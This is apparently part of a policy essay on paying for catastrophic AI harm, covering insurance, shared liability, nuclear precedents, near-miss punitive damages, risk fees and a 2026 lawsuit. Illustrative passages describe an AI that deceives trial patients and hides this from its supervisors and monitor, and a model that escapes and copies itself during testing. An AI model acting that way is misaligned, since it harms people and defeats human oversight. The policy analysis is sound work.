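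Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, offers a reason why AI shares in particular might fall as the risk of extinction rises. In his model, investors pay extra for AI shares as insurance, because the shares would soar if AI took over the investors' jobs. The more likely such a breakthrough is to kill everyone, the less often the insurance pays out, and the less extra investors will pay for it. The fall in price reflects only the investors' loss of insurance, not the value of the lives lost. The result should be treated with caution because Chen had AI agents write nearly all of the paper, and he admits in a preface that they mishandled the mathematics of extinction.

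An investor who expects others to become frightened while there is still time to trade can profit by selling shares now and buying them back when the price drops. Share prices can therefore respond to an alarming research result, a near miss or the prospect of strict regulation. They respond to extinction itself only to the extent that the prospect of it frightens people beforehand.

### What Anthropic told its investors

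In its registration statement, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Ortutay counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts them at 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's, and calls them the wildest in the history of share offerings. On thezvi's close reading, though, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment failures as ordinary business problems.

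The document's purpose partly explains this, since risk factors warn buyers about ways to lose money. In a passage Ortutay quotes, Anthropic admits that its models could develop faster than its safety measures, and lists the consequences as safety incidents, regulatory intervention, reputational harm and damage to "our business". Lawsuits and new regulations fit that format because they reduce profits. Human extinction would leave no shareholders, so it has no entry of its own in a list of their losses.

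Commentators noticed the gap. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) published a set of joke risk factors six weeks before the real ones. One begins to explain the company's "terminal value", the accountants' term for profits in the distant future, then breaks off because the company doesn't want anyone thinking about the word "terminal". On the day of the listing, The Algorithmic Bridge observed that dead shareholders can't sell and asked whether the market had priced that in. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) was concerned with people outside the market, and complained that investors can buy the upside but nobody can pay to avoid the downside.

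Anthropic's share price is not enough to answer The Algorithmic Bridge's question. The shares opened a third above the offer price, more than three weeks after the warning became public. Investors may have thought extinction very unlikely, or they may equally have thought it quite likely but irrelevant to their returns. The price would have been much the same in either case.

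## Making more money available after a disaster: required insurance, shared liability and state cover

A million deaths would cost about fifty times the cash that Anthropic had after its share sale. Lawmakers could narrow that gap by requiring developers to hold more assets or buy insurance, by making rivals pay what the responsible developer cannot, or by promising public money. Any of these would help victims if the courts still worked after the disaster. Whether they also make developers careful depends on who expects to pay and whether the amount falls when a developer takes more care.

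### Requiring a minimum of assets

The simplest rule bars anyone with less than a set amount of money from a dangerous activity. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) analyses this rule for a government that can see how much people own but not how careful they are. The rule keeps out the people who would take the least care and are most likely to go ahead when the risk isn't worth it. But it also keeps out some poor people whose activity would do more good than harm.

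Shavell finds that the best requirement is therefore always lower than the possible harm. A company that could pay for 95% of the harm already takes nearly the right amount of care, so excluding it would prevent very little damage and lose whatever good the company does.

A rule of this kind aimed at a $5 billion accident would stop a start-up with $10 million but let every large AI developer continue. For a $10 trillion disaster, even requiring $1 trillion in cash would stop every developer. That amounts to a ban on frontier development, and people who want a ban could argue for one directly.

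A smaller requirement could still help with AI by stopping developers from spending the money before a plaintiff wins. If Anthropic had to keep $100 billion in reserve, at least that much would be available to victims who won a case in 2030. The burden would be heavy, since the reserve would tie up two-fifths of the company's cash, which it raised mainly to buy computing. Shavell notes that asset requirements do less harm when companies can raise more capital, and few companies have raised capital as easily as the leading AI developers.

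### Requiring insurance

Required insurance lets a company with little money stay in business if it pays for the risk it creates. Shavell's example is a person with $100,000 whose activity has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, he expects to pay $1,000, because he can lose only what he has. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000. He pays this up front for a possible loss that would otherwise have fallen mostly on others.

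If the insurer can see how careful he is and sets the premium to match, he also has more reason to be careful. Cutting the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point saves him $100 without insurance and $500 in premiums with the policy.

If an insurer can't observe how careful a developer is, insurance makes the developer less careful, which economists call moral hazard. If the developer could have paid for the harm itself, the insurer now pays instead. If the harm far exceeds the developer's assets, it would lose everything with or without insurance, but paying the premium has left it with less to lose.

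In the earlier example, a developer has $100 billion and could cause $10 trillion in harm. Suppose the law requires its assets and insurance to add up to $1 trillion.

| | Care ($bn) | Chance of disaster | Expected harm ($bn) | Developer's total expected cost ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 0.69 | 1% | 100 | 1.7 |
| Insurer can see care | 3.0 | 0.1% | 10 | 4.0 |
| Insurer can't see care | 0.59 | 1.1% | 111 | 11.7 |

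If the insurer can observe how much care the developer takes, it charges a premium of about $900 million, and expected harm falls by 90%. If it can't, it has to assume the worst and charges about $10 billion. The developer then has $90 billion left to lose and takes slightly less care than it did without insurance.

Compulsory insurance can stop a developer from taking on a harmful project even when the insurer can't observe how careful the developer is. Without insurance, the developer would go ahead with a project that earned it $5 billion but cost society about $100 billion on average. If it had to pay the premium, it would drop the project. Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance is better than a pure asset requirement when insurers can observe care. When they can't, either rule may be better, depending on whether the greater danger is carelessness or too much of the activity.

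Insurance gives a developer no reason to reduce the part of a harm that exceeds the policy's limit. The $2 billion system described earlier would shut down every copy of a model and reduce a disaster from $10 trillion to $1 trillion. If the developer had to carry $1 trillion of insurance, it and its insurer would pay the full $1 trillion with or without the system, so building it would not lower the premium. If the requirement were $2 trillion and the chance of disaster 1%, the system would halve their expected payment from $20 billion to $10 billion, and the developer would build it.

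Required insurance would also prevent some worthwhile activities. A person with $8,000 cannot pay a $10,000 premium, even for an activity worth $15,000 to him. Shavell thinks this is less of a problem for companies, which can borrow against the profits they expect. For them he favours compulsory cover for the whole harm, provided insurers can observe how much care they take. He leaves out benefits to other people. A developer whose cheap medical tool saves many lives can't borrow against the value of those lives, so a premium could close it down even though the tool did more good than harm.

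He would also not apply such rules where the only people at risk are the company's customers, who can take their business elsewhere.

### What happened when Texas required cover

In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring oil and gas producers to buy private cover for damage they could not pay for themselves. Until then, a small producer could pollute, go bankrupt and leave the cleanup to the state. Four out of five producers had revenue of about $1 million a year or less. The cover was a bond, a guarantee by an outside company to pay if the producer does not. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers based the price on a producer's ability to pay for environmental damage and on its safety record.

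Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the rule's effect by comparing the output of producers that already had a bond with that of producers that did not need one yet. Each producer had to comply when its annual licence came up for renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, so producers could not choose when to comply. In other years, renewing a licence made no measurable difference to a small producer's output.

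According to Boomhower's online appendix, 15% of producers quit in the year of the change, up from 9% the year before. Among the smallest fifth, the share rose from 17% to 28%, while among the largest fifth it stayed at 7%. After allowing for oil prices and other factors, the rule raised the exit rate by five to seven percentage points. The smallest four-fifths of producers cut their output by about 5%. The smallest three-fifths transferred 13% of their best leases to other companies that year, against 4% in neighbouring years. Most of the production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

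Environmental outcomes improved. Before the rule, producers that shut down left about eight orphan wells, which nobody pays to seal, for every hundred leases they operated, and afterwards they left between two and three. Violations of water-protection rules fell by a little under a quarter. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well out of control, fell by 69% for each drilling rig in use, or by 51% when Boomhower measured the change against neighbouring Louisiana. The blowout result is the weakest because blowouts are rare and Boomhower could not reliably match them to individual companies, so it relies on statewide totals before and after the rule.

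In Texas, compulsory cover had the effect that theory predicts when insurers can tell safe customers from dangerous ones. It raised costs for bad operators, and many of them left. But Texas insurers had years of records on thousands of similar companies and could estimate the cost of an abandoned well. An AI insurer has neither advantage for an unprecedented catastrophe. The largest Texas producers, which already had a lot to lose, hardly changed their behaviour. The study therefore supports compulsory cover much more strongly for small companies that build products on AI models than for Anthropic or Google.

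### Insurance for frontier developers

Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, thinks insurance can reduce harm in spite of moral hazard, and he expects the largest gains where nothing else restrains the insured company. He therefore sees the most promise in insuring against accidents that do more than $100 million of damage to people who aren't the company's customers, and that are rare enough for managers to ignore. One of his examples is a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other companies' servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

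Insurers do not always make their customers safer. Critics point to insurers that charged too little to win business, and to others whose safety checks became a formality. Some helped customers hide information that could have been used against them. Trout blames much of this on the type of insurer and the structure of the market. He argues for a narrow requirement that covers a few major developers against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, rather than a broad one covering every kind of AI accident. One specialised insurer would sell the cover, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Developers could not use a pure captive, an insurer that a company sets up to insure only itself, because they would be paying premiums to themselves and no outsider would have money at risk.

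A single insurer has no rivals to undercut, and it keeps the benefit of any safety research it pays for. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, draws this lesson from American nuclear power, where one pool sells all the liability insurance and sends engineers to inspect the plants. A separate mutual, which insures the plants' owners, requires them to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that also inspects plants. The institute once took warnings that a utility's managers had ignored to the utility's board and the government regulator, and the company's two most senior executives lost their jobs.

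The insurance money itself would make little difference to the largest developers. Trout thinks insurers could supply at most about $20 billion for one company. That much would raise what victims could collect from Anthropic from $249 billion to $269 billion. On the cost curve used earlier, if Anthropic considered only those sums, it would spend another $77 million on care, and the chance of a $10 trillion disaster would fall from 0.40% to 0.37%.

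The premium could matter more, because someone outside the company has to estimate the risk, which would help when developers underestimate it. Suppose a developer thinks its model has a 0.001% chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage, while its insurer puts the chance at 0.1%. Without insurance, the developer would budget $200,000 a year for the risk. The insurer would charge at least $20 million a year, and probably more, since insurers charge extra when they are unsure of the odds.

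A high premium makes a developer safer only if the premium falls when the developer improves its safety. This is Shavell's condition, and it is the hardest one to meet for AI. Insurers have no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium, so Trout expects them to model the causes of an accident instead, as nuclear insurers do. But a model's safety is harder to inspect than a reactor's pumps and valves, because researchers still disagree about which tests show that a model is safe. An insurer that could not tell a good precaution from a useless one would charge a high premium because of its uncertainty. Developers would then have a reason to scale back development or to please the inspector, but little reason to choose the precautions that work.

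Insurers also need to know the most they could lose. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a bounded maximum loss as a condition for insuring any risk. Insurers will therefore limit what each policy pays, and somebody else will have to bear the damage above that limit.

### Making rivals pay for each other

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if one frontier developer caused a catastrophe and ran out of money, the others would jointly owe the remainder. Each would pay in proportion to how risky it was, under a formula based on factors such as its computing power and AI revenue. He takes the idea from US state insurance guaranty associations, which collect money from surviving insurers to protect the customers of a bankrupt one.

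Suppose a disaster costs $1 trillion and the responsible developer has only $100 billion. Under shared liability, the other developers owe the remaining $900 billion, and one that accounts for a fifth of their combined risk owes $180 billion. A developer that might owe that much has a strong interest in how its rivals behave. Friedman expects developers to respond by agreeing on safety standards, paying for outside audits and sharing tools that keep models under control. They might also set up a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done, and offer better terms to members that take more precautions.

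Shared liability improves safety only if developers can influence one another. On the same cost curve, with a possible harm of $10 trillion, a developer acting alone with $100 billion at stake spends $690 million on care. Five such developers sharing liability, with $500 billion at stake between them, would each spend $2.3 billion if they could agree on how careful each should be. If they could not influence one another, each would still spend $690 million.

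Influencing another developer costs money, and each company would rather that someone else paid. If inspecting a careless developer cost $1 billion and saved its four rivals $3 billion in expected payments, each rival would save only $750 million. None would pay for the inspection alone, although all four would gain by sharing the cost. A mutual insurer could divide the cost among them, which is probably the best reason to set one up. A handful of frontier developers should find sharing costs easier than hundreds of companies would.

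If the formula bases a developer's share on its computing power and revenue, the developer can reduce what it owes by being smaller, but not by spending $1 billion on better containment. Counting precautions in the formula would fix this, but someone would have to judge how effective they are, which insurers also find difficult.

Cooperation between rivals can also hurt the public. Friedman suggests explicitly exempting developers' safety agreements from antitrust law. Developers who meet to negotiate these agreements could also agree to keep prices high, or to adopt a safety standard that only the largest companies can afford. Joint liability also gives every developer a reason to hope that victims lose their cases. A company that learned of a rival's dangerous mistake might warn the rival privately and not tell the authorities, because it would share the cost of a large judgment.

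A company might become careless if its rivals would cover part of the harm it caused. Friedman's main answer is that the rivals should pay only after the responsible company has lost everything it has, so that it has as much to lose as it would without shared liability. He would allow exceptions, for example if the company's collapse would send its staff and technology to a more reckless competitor, and he suggests making any rescue a loan. Those exceptions would probably apply most often to the largest developers, which could come to expect them.

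The scheme is weakest when the whole industry is in trouble. Rivals might still be able to pay after one company's bug caused a $500 billion outage, because they might keep their customers and win some of the failed company's. But if one company's model killed a million people, customers and governments would probably turn against every similar model, and the companies' share prices would fall together just when they owed the money. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX were worth about $3.6 trillion in total at the values reported between March and November 2026, before any disaster. That is a little over a quarter of the $13 trillion harm. Adding Google and Meta would raise the total considerably, provided that courts could reach the parent companies. Friedman's benchmark for a catastrophe is the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

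### How nuclear operators share the cost of an accident

American nuclear operators have been under a form of shared liability for decades. The Price-Anderson Act, which limits their liability, requires them to carry $500 million of ordinary liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every owner pays up to $158 million for each of its reactors, no matter whose reactor failed. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calls these payments retrospective premiums because owners pay them only after an accident.

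The pool contains 95 reactors, so it could raise about $15 billion. A 5% surcharge, or about $7.9 million per reactor, could bring in another $750 million. This explains why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the total at more than $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that sum. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance*, Congress has committed itself only to decide whether victims need further relief. Europe's arrangements are smaller. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists three layers under the Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability: at least €700 million from private insurance, at least €500 million from national governments and at least €300 million from the member states jointly.

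This division of costs does little to punish the operator at fault. The owner of a single reactor that caused $16 billion of damage would pay about $166 million, or 1%, and lose its reactor. Insurance would cover the first $500 million, and the other owners would pay nearly all the rest. Owners therefore have a reason to watch one another, which helps to explain why the industry's own inspectors have so much power. In Friedman's scheme, by contrast, the responsible company would have to spend all its own money before anyone else paid.

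The cap means that operators pay nothing for damage above $16 billion. If an accident did $100 billion of damage, they and their insurers would pay about a sixth of it. Congress accepted this to attract private investment to nuclear power, so the cap was a decision about how many plants the country should have as well as how safe they should be. It made some plants worth building that might not have been if their owners had to cover every possible loss.

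### Applying the nuclear model to AI

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the closest parallel to frontier AI, and notes that the US cap on nuclear liability equals the most insurance the industry can get. Copying that rule exactly for AI would be a mistake. If insurers can supply at most $20 billion of cover for one developer, a cap at that level would protect $229 billion of Anthropic's cash that victims can claim today.

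In his nuclear paper, Trout suggests a much higher cap, well above what developers could pay themselves, together with compulsory insurance. The developer would be strictly liable for what he calls critical AI occurrences, events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. It alone would be liable, so victims would not have to sue the cloud provider and the customer as well, and one accident would not trigger several companies' policies. The drawback is that a customer who used the model recklessly would owe nothing, although Trout cites research suggesting that customers can do less to prevent harm as models act more independently. Courts would also have to decide which events qualify, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over this because an AI incident is harder to define than a release of radiation.

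Trout doubts that a cap far above about $200 billion would make developers more careful. He thinks extra spending can buy only so much safety against very rare disasters, so a higher cap would mainly reduce AI development. He is right if developers with $200 billion at stake have already bought every precaution that works. Under the cost curve used here, however, a company with $10 trillion at stake spends $5.3 billion on care, while one with $200 billion at stake spends $1.4 billion. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth for AI. Full liability should also reduce development when the risk outweighs the benefit. Trout counts that reduction as a loss because he expects frontier AI to bring large benefits to people who don't pay for it.

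His figure also dates from 2024, when developers were much poorer. Anthropic's cash now exceeds it. A $200 billion cap today would reduce the company's potential losses, and if it considered only money, it would cut its spending on care from about $1.6 billion to $1.4 billion. The chance of a $10 trillion disaster would then rise from 0.40% to 0.50%. Any fixed cap can have this effect, so lawmakers would have to raise it as developers grew.

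The cap does not settle who pays for harm above it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026) calls for the American government to cover AI catastrophes above layers of private insurance, on the model of the nuclear scheme. It argues that a public promise would give insurers the confidence to sell more cover and stop them from withdrawing it suddenly after a bad accident. In return, the government could demand, for example, security measures, disclosure or a share of the premiums. The paper also notes that the nuclear scheme has earned the government a little money. This is weak reassurance, because anyone who insures a rare disaster makes money in the years when it doesn't happen.

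A state promise to compensate victims is the only proposal here that could cover most of a $13 trillion harm, about two-fifths of a year's American output. The state would have to tax or borrow from people who had no part in causing the harm. Without a charge to the developer, the promise would not improve safety. In the example, a $100 billion developer would still lose everything in a disaster, so it would spend $690 million on care whether or not the state paid victims the other $9.9 trillion. More private insurance would make it easier for AI companies to stay in business, which is useful if they are less active than they should be and harmful if they are already taking too much risk.

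A fee that reflected the risk would change this, because the developer would pay much less if it were careful. A fair price for covering that $9.9 trillion would be $99 billion if the developer spent $690 million on care, and about $1 billion if it spent $5.3 billion. The government could cover the developer and charge it the fee directly, or it could reinsure private insurers, as it does for terrorism, and collect the fee through them. Trout prefers direct cover because the government would then set the developer's price without an insurer in between.

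The nuclear scheme shows how easily a government can get the price wrong. When the American government covered nuclear operators directly, it set the fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. Trout observes that an operator could lower this fee only by designing a less powerful plant, not by running it more safely. His plan would charge AI developers before they train a model, with fees based on estimates of the risk.

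## Making developers pay or stop before a disaster: near-miss damages, risk fees and injunctions

A government that charges a developer a fee before a training run can collect it while the developer still has money. Damages for near misses, court orders and safety rules also take effect before a disaster can bankrupt the developer. But all these measures require somebody to judge the danger of a disaster that has not happened, and much of the disagreement among their supporters is about who that should be.

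### Damages for a disaster that did not happen

Weil illustrates near-miss damages with an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and from a weaker AI system that monitors it. The drug makes the patients seriously ill, and they sue. A system with more ambitious goals might have hidden its behaviour until it could do far more damage, and the people who deployed this one could not have been confident that its behaviour would come to light so early.

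Suppose an AI system causes 100 patients $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that deploying it carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe averaging $1 trillion in harm, which nobody could compensate. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion. Weil would let the patients split that amount as punitive damages, $20 million each, on top of their $100,000, so that the developer pays for the whole risk it took.

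His formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, S, appears in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, as a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated it when the developer trained or released the system.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is all the expected harm that is small enough to compensate.
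- EP measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury also reduce the large risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the large risk, and 0.2 if they cut the large risk by only a tenth.
- EA is the average of that measure over all the compensable harms.

In the clinical trial, each patient suffered a hundredth of the harm and all the injuries were alike, so S is a hundredth of $2 billion, or $20 million. The last fraction matters when injuries differ. Suppose another 100 patients each suffer $100,000 of harm because the system miscalculated their doses, and EP is 1 for the deception but 0.2 for the dosing errors. Each deceived patient would then receive about $16.7 million in punitive damages and each misdosed patient about $3.3 million. The total is still $2 billion, but the developer has five times as much reason to prevent the deception as the dosing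 errors.

### When near misses are rare

In the example, the deception is certain to happen. If there was only a 10% chance of it when the developer released the system, CT is $1 million instead of $10 million, and the formula gives each patient $200 million, or $20 billion in total. Before release, the developer has a 10% chance of paying that total, so its expected payment is $2 billion, which is the right amount.

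To keep this result, courts would have to estimate how likely the incident had been, as well as how likely the catastrophe was. Weil's simplification, that finding CT only requires estimating how much harm the system has actually done, would lose it. With actual harm in the formula, the total award is $2 billion however unlikely the incident was, so the developer in this example expects to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk.

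Properly calculated awards grow as near misses become less likely, and they soon exceed what a company can pay. In Filan's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil imagines a system that carries a 0.01% risk of a million deaths and a 0.0001% risk of human extinction. At $13 million a life, the first risk comes to $1.3 billion and the second to about $104 billion. If the near miss was certain to happen, the award would be about $105 billion, which Anthropic could pay from its cash. If the near miss had a 10% chance of happening, the award would have to be about $1.05 trillion, roughly what the whole company was worth a few days after its listing. A one in a thousand chance of extinction, as in design B, comes to $104 trillion, which would be impossible to collect.

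Damages for near misses improve a company's incentives even when it can't pay them in full. Suppose the company with $100 billion that could cause a $10 trillion disaster has on average nine near misses for every disaster, the same precautions prevent both, and a court takes everything it has after either. It would then stand to lose its $100 billion ten times as often. On the earlier cost curve, it would spend $3.0 billion on care instead of $690 million, which would cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.1%. A company with $1 trillion would take the same care under ordinary damages. Near misses would have to be about a hundred times as common as disasters to bring the $100 billion company's care up to the best level.

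Weil accepts that his proposal works poorly where near misses are unlikely, but he sees no strong reason to expect them to be. An attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 partly supports him. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", which is also Weil's term for a near miss (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). But the incident is evidence about agents that break into computers. Someone who used a model to design a pathogen might succeed the first time, with no smaller accident beforehand.

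If near misses are rare, his fallback is compulsory insurance, with the required coverage rising with a system's dangerous capabilities. That would help only up to the limits of what insurers will cover. In the interview he says that policies are usually limited to around $10 billion, though in his paper he assumed that risks up to $1 trillion were insurable. He would start by assuming a low limit and let developers prove that they could buy more coverage. A developer that could show a $100 billion policy would owe ordinary damages for harms up to $100 billion, and only larger risks would count towards N.

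### Hiding small incidents

A developer could also respond by preventing the small accidents and leaving the large risk alone. The formula limits the gain from doing this. If the developer retrains the clinical-trial system so that it deceives only 50 patients, and N stays the same, each of the 50 receives $40 million in punitive damages. The developer still owes $2 billion in total and saves only the compensation for the patients it no longer deceives.

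Weil acknowledges that this protection fails if a developer prevents every visible incident, because it then owes no punitive damages, however dangerous its system remains. If courts used actual harm for CT, halving the chance of an incident would halve the developer's expected punitive damages, even if the risk of catastrophe did not change.

A developer could also avoid paying near-miss damages by keeping the incident secret. Weil's patients knew that they were ill, but a company may not learn that an AI agent has entered its systems unless the developer reports it. A developer that would owe $2 billion for an incident has a much stronger reason to keep quiet than one that would owe only the cost of a clean-up. Near-miss damages would therefore work better alongside a duty to report incidents, with penalties for concealment that apply even when little harm resulted.

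### Asking a jury about tiny probabilities

Weil suggests courts could estimate N from tests of the model. For each way the model might cause a catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the chance that it is able to, and another the chance that it would if able. If the model has a 20% chance of being able to carry out an attack that would do $1 trillion of harm, and a 1% chance of attempting it if able, that attack adds $2 billion to N. The total is a minimum, because the testers will not have thought of every way the model could cause a catastrophe.

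A difference of a few percentage points between experts' estimates can change the award by billions of dollars. If the developer's expert put the chance of an attempt at 0.1% and the patients' expert put it at 10%, the punitive damages would be $200 million under the first estimate and $20 billion under the second.

Weil defends asking juries to estimate the risk on several grounds. Any programme to reduce AI risk depends on some estimate of how large the risk is, even if nobody writes it down. Juries would make their estimates after a specific system had failed in a specific way, so they would know more than a regulator who has to set rules beforehand. He also thinks any one jury needn't be accurate as long as developers expect to pay roughly for the risks they take, because errors in both directions would cancel out.

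Hindsight helps less than this suggests. Weil also says the failure should not change the probabilities that go into N, because the developer did not know about the failure when it made its decision. The failure can help testers choose which dangers to examine, and it may reveal what the developer should have known. But a jury that used it to conclude that the system had been very dangerous all along would not be following Weil's rule.

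Errors in jury awards don't cancel out when a company can't pay the largest ones. Suppose the right award is $200 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $100 billion or $300 billion. A developer with $249 billion pays either $100 billion or everything it has, so it pays about $175 billion on average.

Trout expects courts' estimates to be ad hoc and to vary widely, and he thinks small harms reliably linked to the large risks will be hard to find. The resulting signal to developers would be so noisy that they might find a strong legal team a better investment than safety. That would also undermine Weil's point about errors, because if money spent on lawyers and expert witnesses lowers awards, the errors will mostly favour the developer.

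### What American law allows

Courts would have to change two long-standing rules on punitive damages. First, they require proof of malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks plaintiffs could seldom provide in AI cases. Second, they compare the punitive award with the victim's actual loss, because the Supreme Court has held that a grossly excessive award violates constitutional due process. The Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. Weil's clinical-trial award is 200 times the compensation. At nine times, the 100 patients would receive $90 million in punitive damages in total, less than a twentieth of the $2 billion risk.

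Some decisions point the other way. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did. But the scheme was a deliberate fraud, and the larger harm would have fallen mainly on the same plaintiff. Weil's proposed award would charge the developer for the danger to people other than the plaintiff.

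Weil argues that state courts have the power to drop the malice requirement, and that Congress or a state legislature could do it faster. With legislation, developers would also know the rule in advance, whereas courts must wait for a case before announcing one. But a statute could not override constitutional limits, and Trout lists due process among his objections. He also objects that the change would reach far beyond AI, because the same rules on punitive damages apply throughout tort law.

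### Charging a fee for each training run

Trout's alternative would require any developer that trains a model above a certain level of computing power to join a government indemnity programme and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would reflect the chance of a disaster, and the government would pay the victims if one happened. This would avoid both juries and punitive damages. The main advantage over damages is that a developer that couldn't afford the fee could not start the run, and so would never create the risk, whereas a bankrupt company escapes part of a judgment.

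A government agency would decide how bad each kind of disaster would be. The probability of each disaster would come from a survey, perhaps yearly, of independent experts, insurers, government bodies and the developers. Respondents might estimate how likely a given disaster is within a given time for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. Developers know things about their models that outsiders don't, and by answering they would reveal what that knowledge implies about the risk without giving away the technical details.

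Nobody can check such answers against the facts, because the disasters are rare and the worst would leave no survivors. Trout therefore uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how the other respondents will answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than respondents predicted.

Suppose the survey asks whether a certain training run carries more than a one in a thousand chance of disaster. Forty per cent of respondents say yes, but on average they predicted that only 25% would. A respondent who says yes scores the natural logarithm of 40/25, or 0.47. One who says no scores the natural logarithm of 60/75, or −0.22, because "no" was less common than predicted. A separate part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

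Respondents do best by answering honestly because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who considers the run dangerous will expect more of her colleagues to agree than a sceptic will. The sceptics' predictions pull the average down, so she expects "yes" to be more common than the average prediction and does best by saying it. The same reasoning leads the sceptic to say "no". This holds only if each respondent believes that a large enough majority of the others are also honest. Even honest answers may be wrong, and if nearly every expert underestimates the danger, the fee will be too low.

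Developers have a reason to understate the risk, since they pay the fee. If 200 people answer, their average estimate is 0.1%, and the agency puts the harm at $10 trillion, the fee is $10 billion. A developer that answers zero instead of 0.1% lowers the average, and therefore the fee, by 1/200, which saves it $50 million. Trout would either make the survey's rewards large enough to outweigh that gain or leave a developer's own answer out of the calculation of its fee. He would also ensure that the vast majority of respondents had no conflict of interest, fine collusion heavily, and reward whistleblowers. Respondents would not be allowed to poll experts privately just before the survey, since they would then know what answers to expect.

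Leaving out a developer's own answer means the developer gains nothing by understating its own risk, but it can still raise its rivals' fees by overstating theirs. Trout sees this as a safeguard, because it would tempt developers to break any agreement to give low answers. But the temptation gives them no more reason to be honest than before, so the survey would have to rely on the independent experts.

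The details of the fee matter as much as the survey. Trout recommends basing it on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the developer's algorithms use it. If the fee depended on nothing else, a developer could lower it by training a smaller model but not by training the same model more safely, unless it persuaded the experts that large models in general had become less dangerous. The $100 billion company would then go back to spending $690 million on care. Trout criticises the nuclear fee that depended on a plant's power output for the same reason. Trout also mentions individual fees, but these would reward a developer's precautions only if the survey covered them.

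Whether anyone trained a frontier model would largely depend on how the agency valued extinction. At $13 million a life, a one in a million chance of extinction adds about $104 billion to the fee, more than a year of Anthropic's revenue at the October rate. Many of the experts in Trout's survey would probably put the chance much higher. That valuation would in effect ban frontier training, but with a valuation low enough for developers to afford the fee, they would pay much less than the expected harm.

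### How the fee differs from a tax

A Pigouvian tax equals the harm an activity does to outsiders, and Trout says his programme can be seen as one. Like a tax, it charges the developer whether or not any harm follows. But the payment also buys a promise to compensate victims, so the developer trades a large, uncertain future cost for a known cost now. That promise is worthless for extinction, so the part of the fee that covers extinction is simply a tax.

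Weil prefers court-awarded damages to a tax because he thinks AI risk differs from carbon emissions. A carbon tax works because a tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it, and because nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, he thinks it is hard to say how much risk one company's decision adds, but often possible to trace a harm to the system that caused it. Trout's survey is meant to supply the price that Weil thinks a tax would lack.

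Trout would spend the revenue on AI programmes that benefit the public, including the safety research that developers need to reduce their fees. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would top up their contributions under a rule called quadratic financing, which gives each project the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If five developers give $1 million each, the project receives $25 million, of which the government pays $20 million. If one developer gives $5 million, the government adds nothing. The rule favours research that several developers find useful, which each would otherwise hope somebody else would fund. It also gives developers a reason to disguise one contributor as many, so it needs defences against fraud.

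### The November 2026 lawsuit

A court can also order a company to stop. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco Superior Court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and its foundation, and two SpaceX companies that develop AI. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI.

The nonprofits want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their most capable one on the day of filing. The other would stop them from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems.

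The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful and unfair business practices. Private plaintiffs can't win damages under this law, so the case does not depend on what the companies could pay. Athrappully describes three public policies that the companies allegedly violate: developing frontier AI safely, not creating a public nuisance, and protecting computers from unauthorised access. The plaintiffs also cite a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI acted autonomously.

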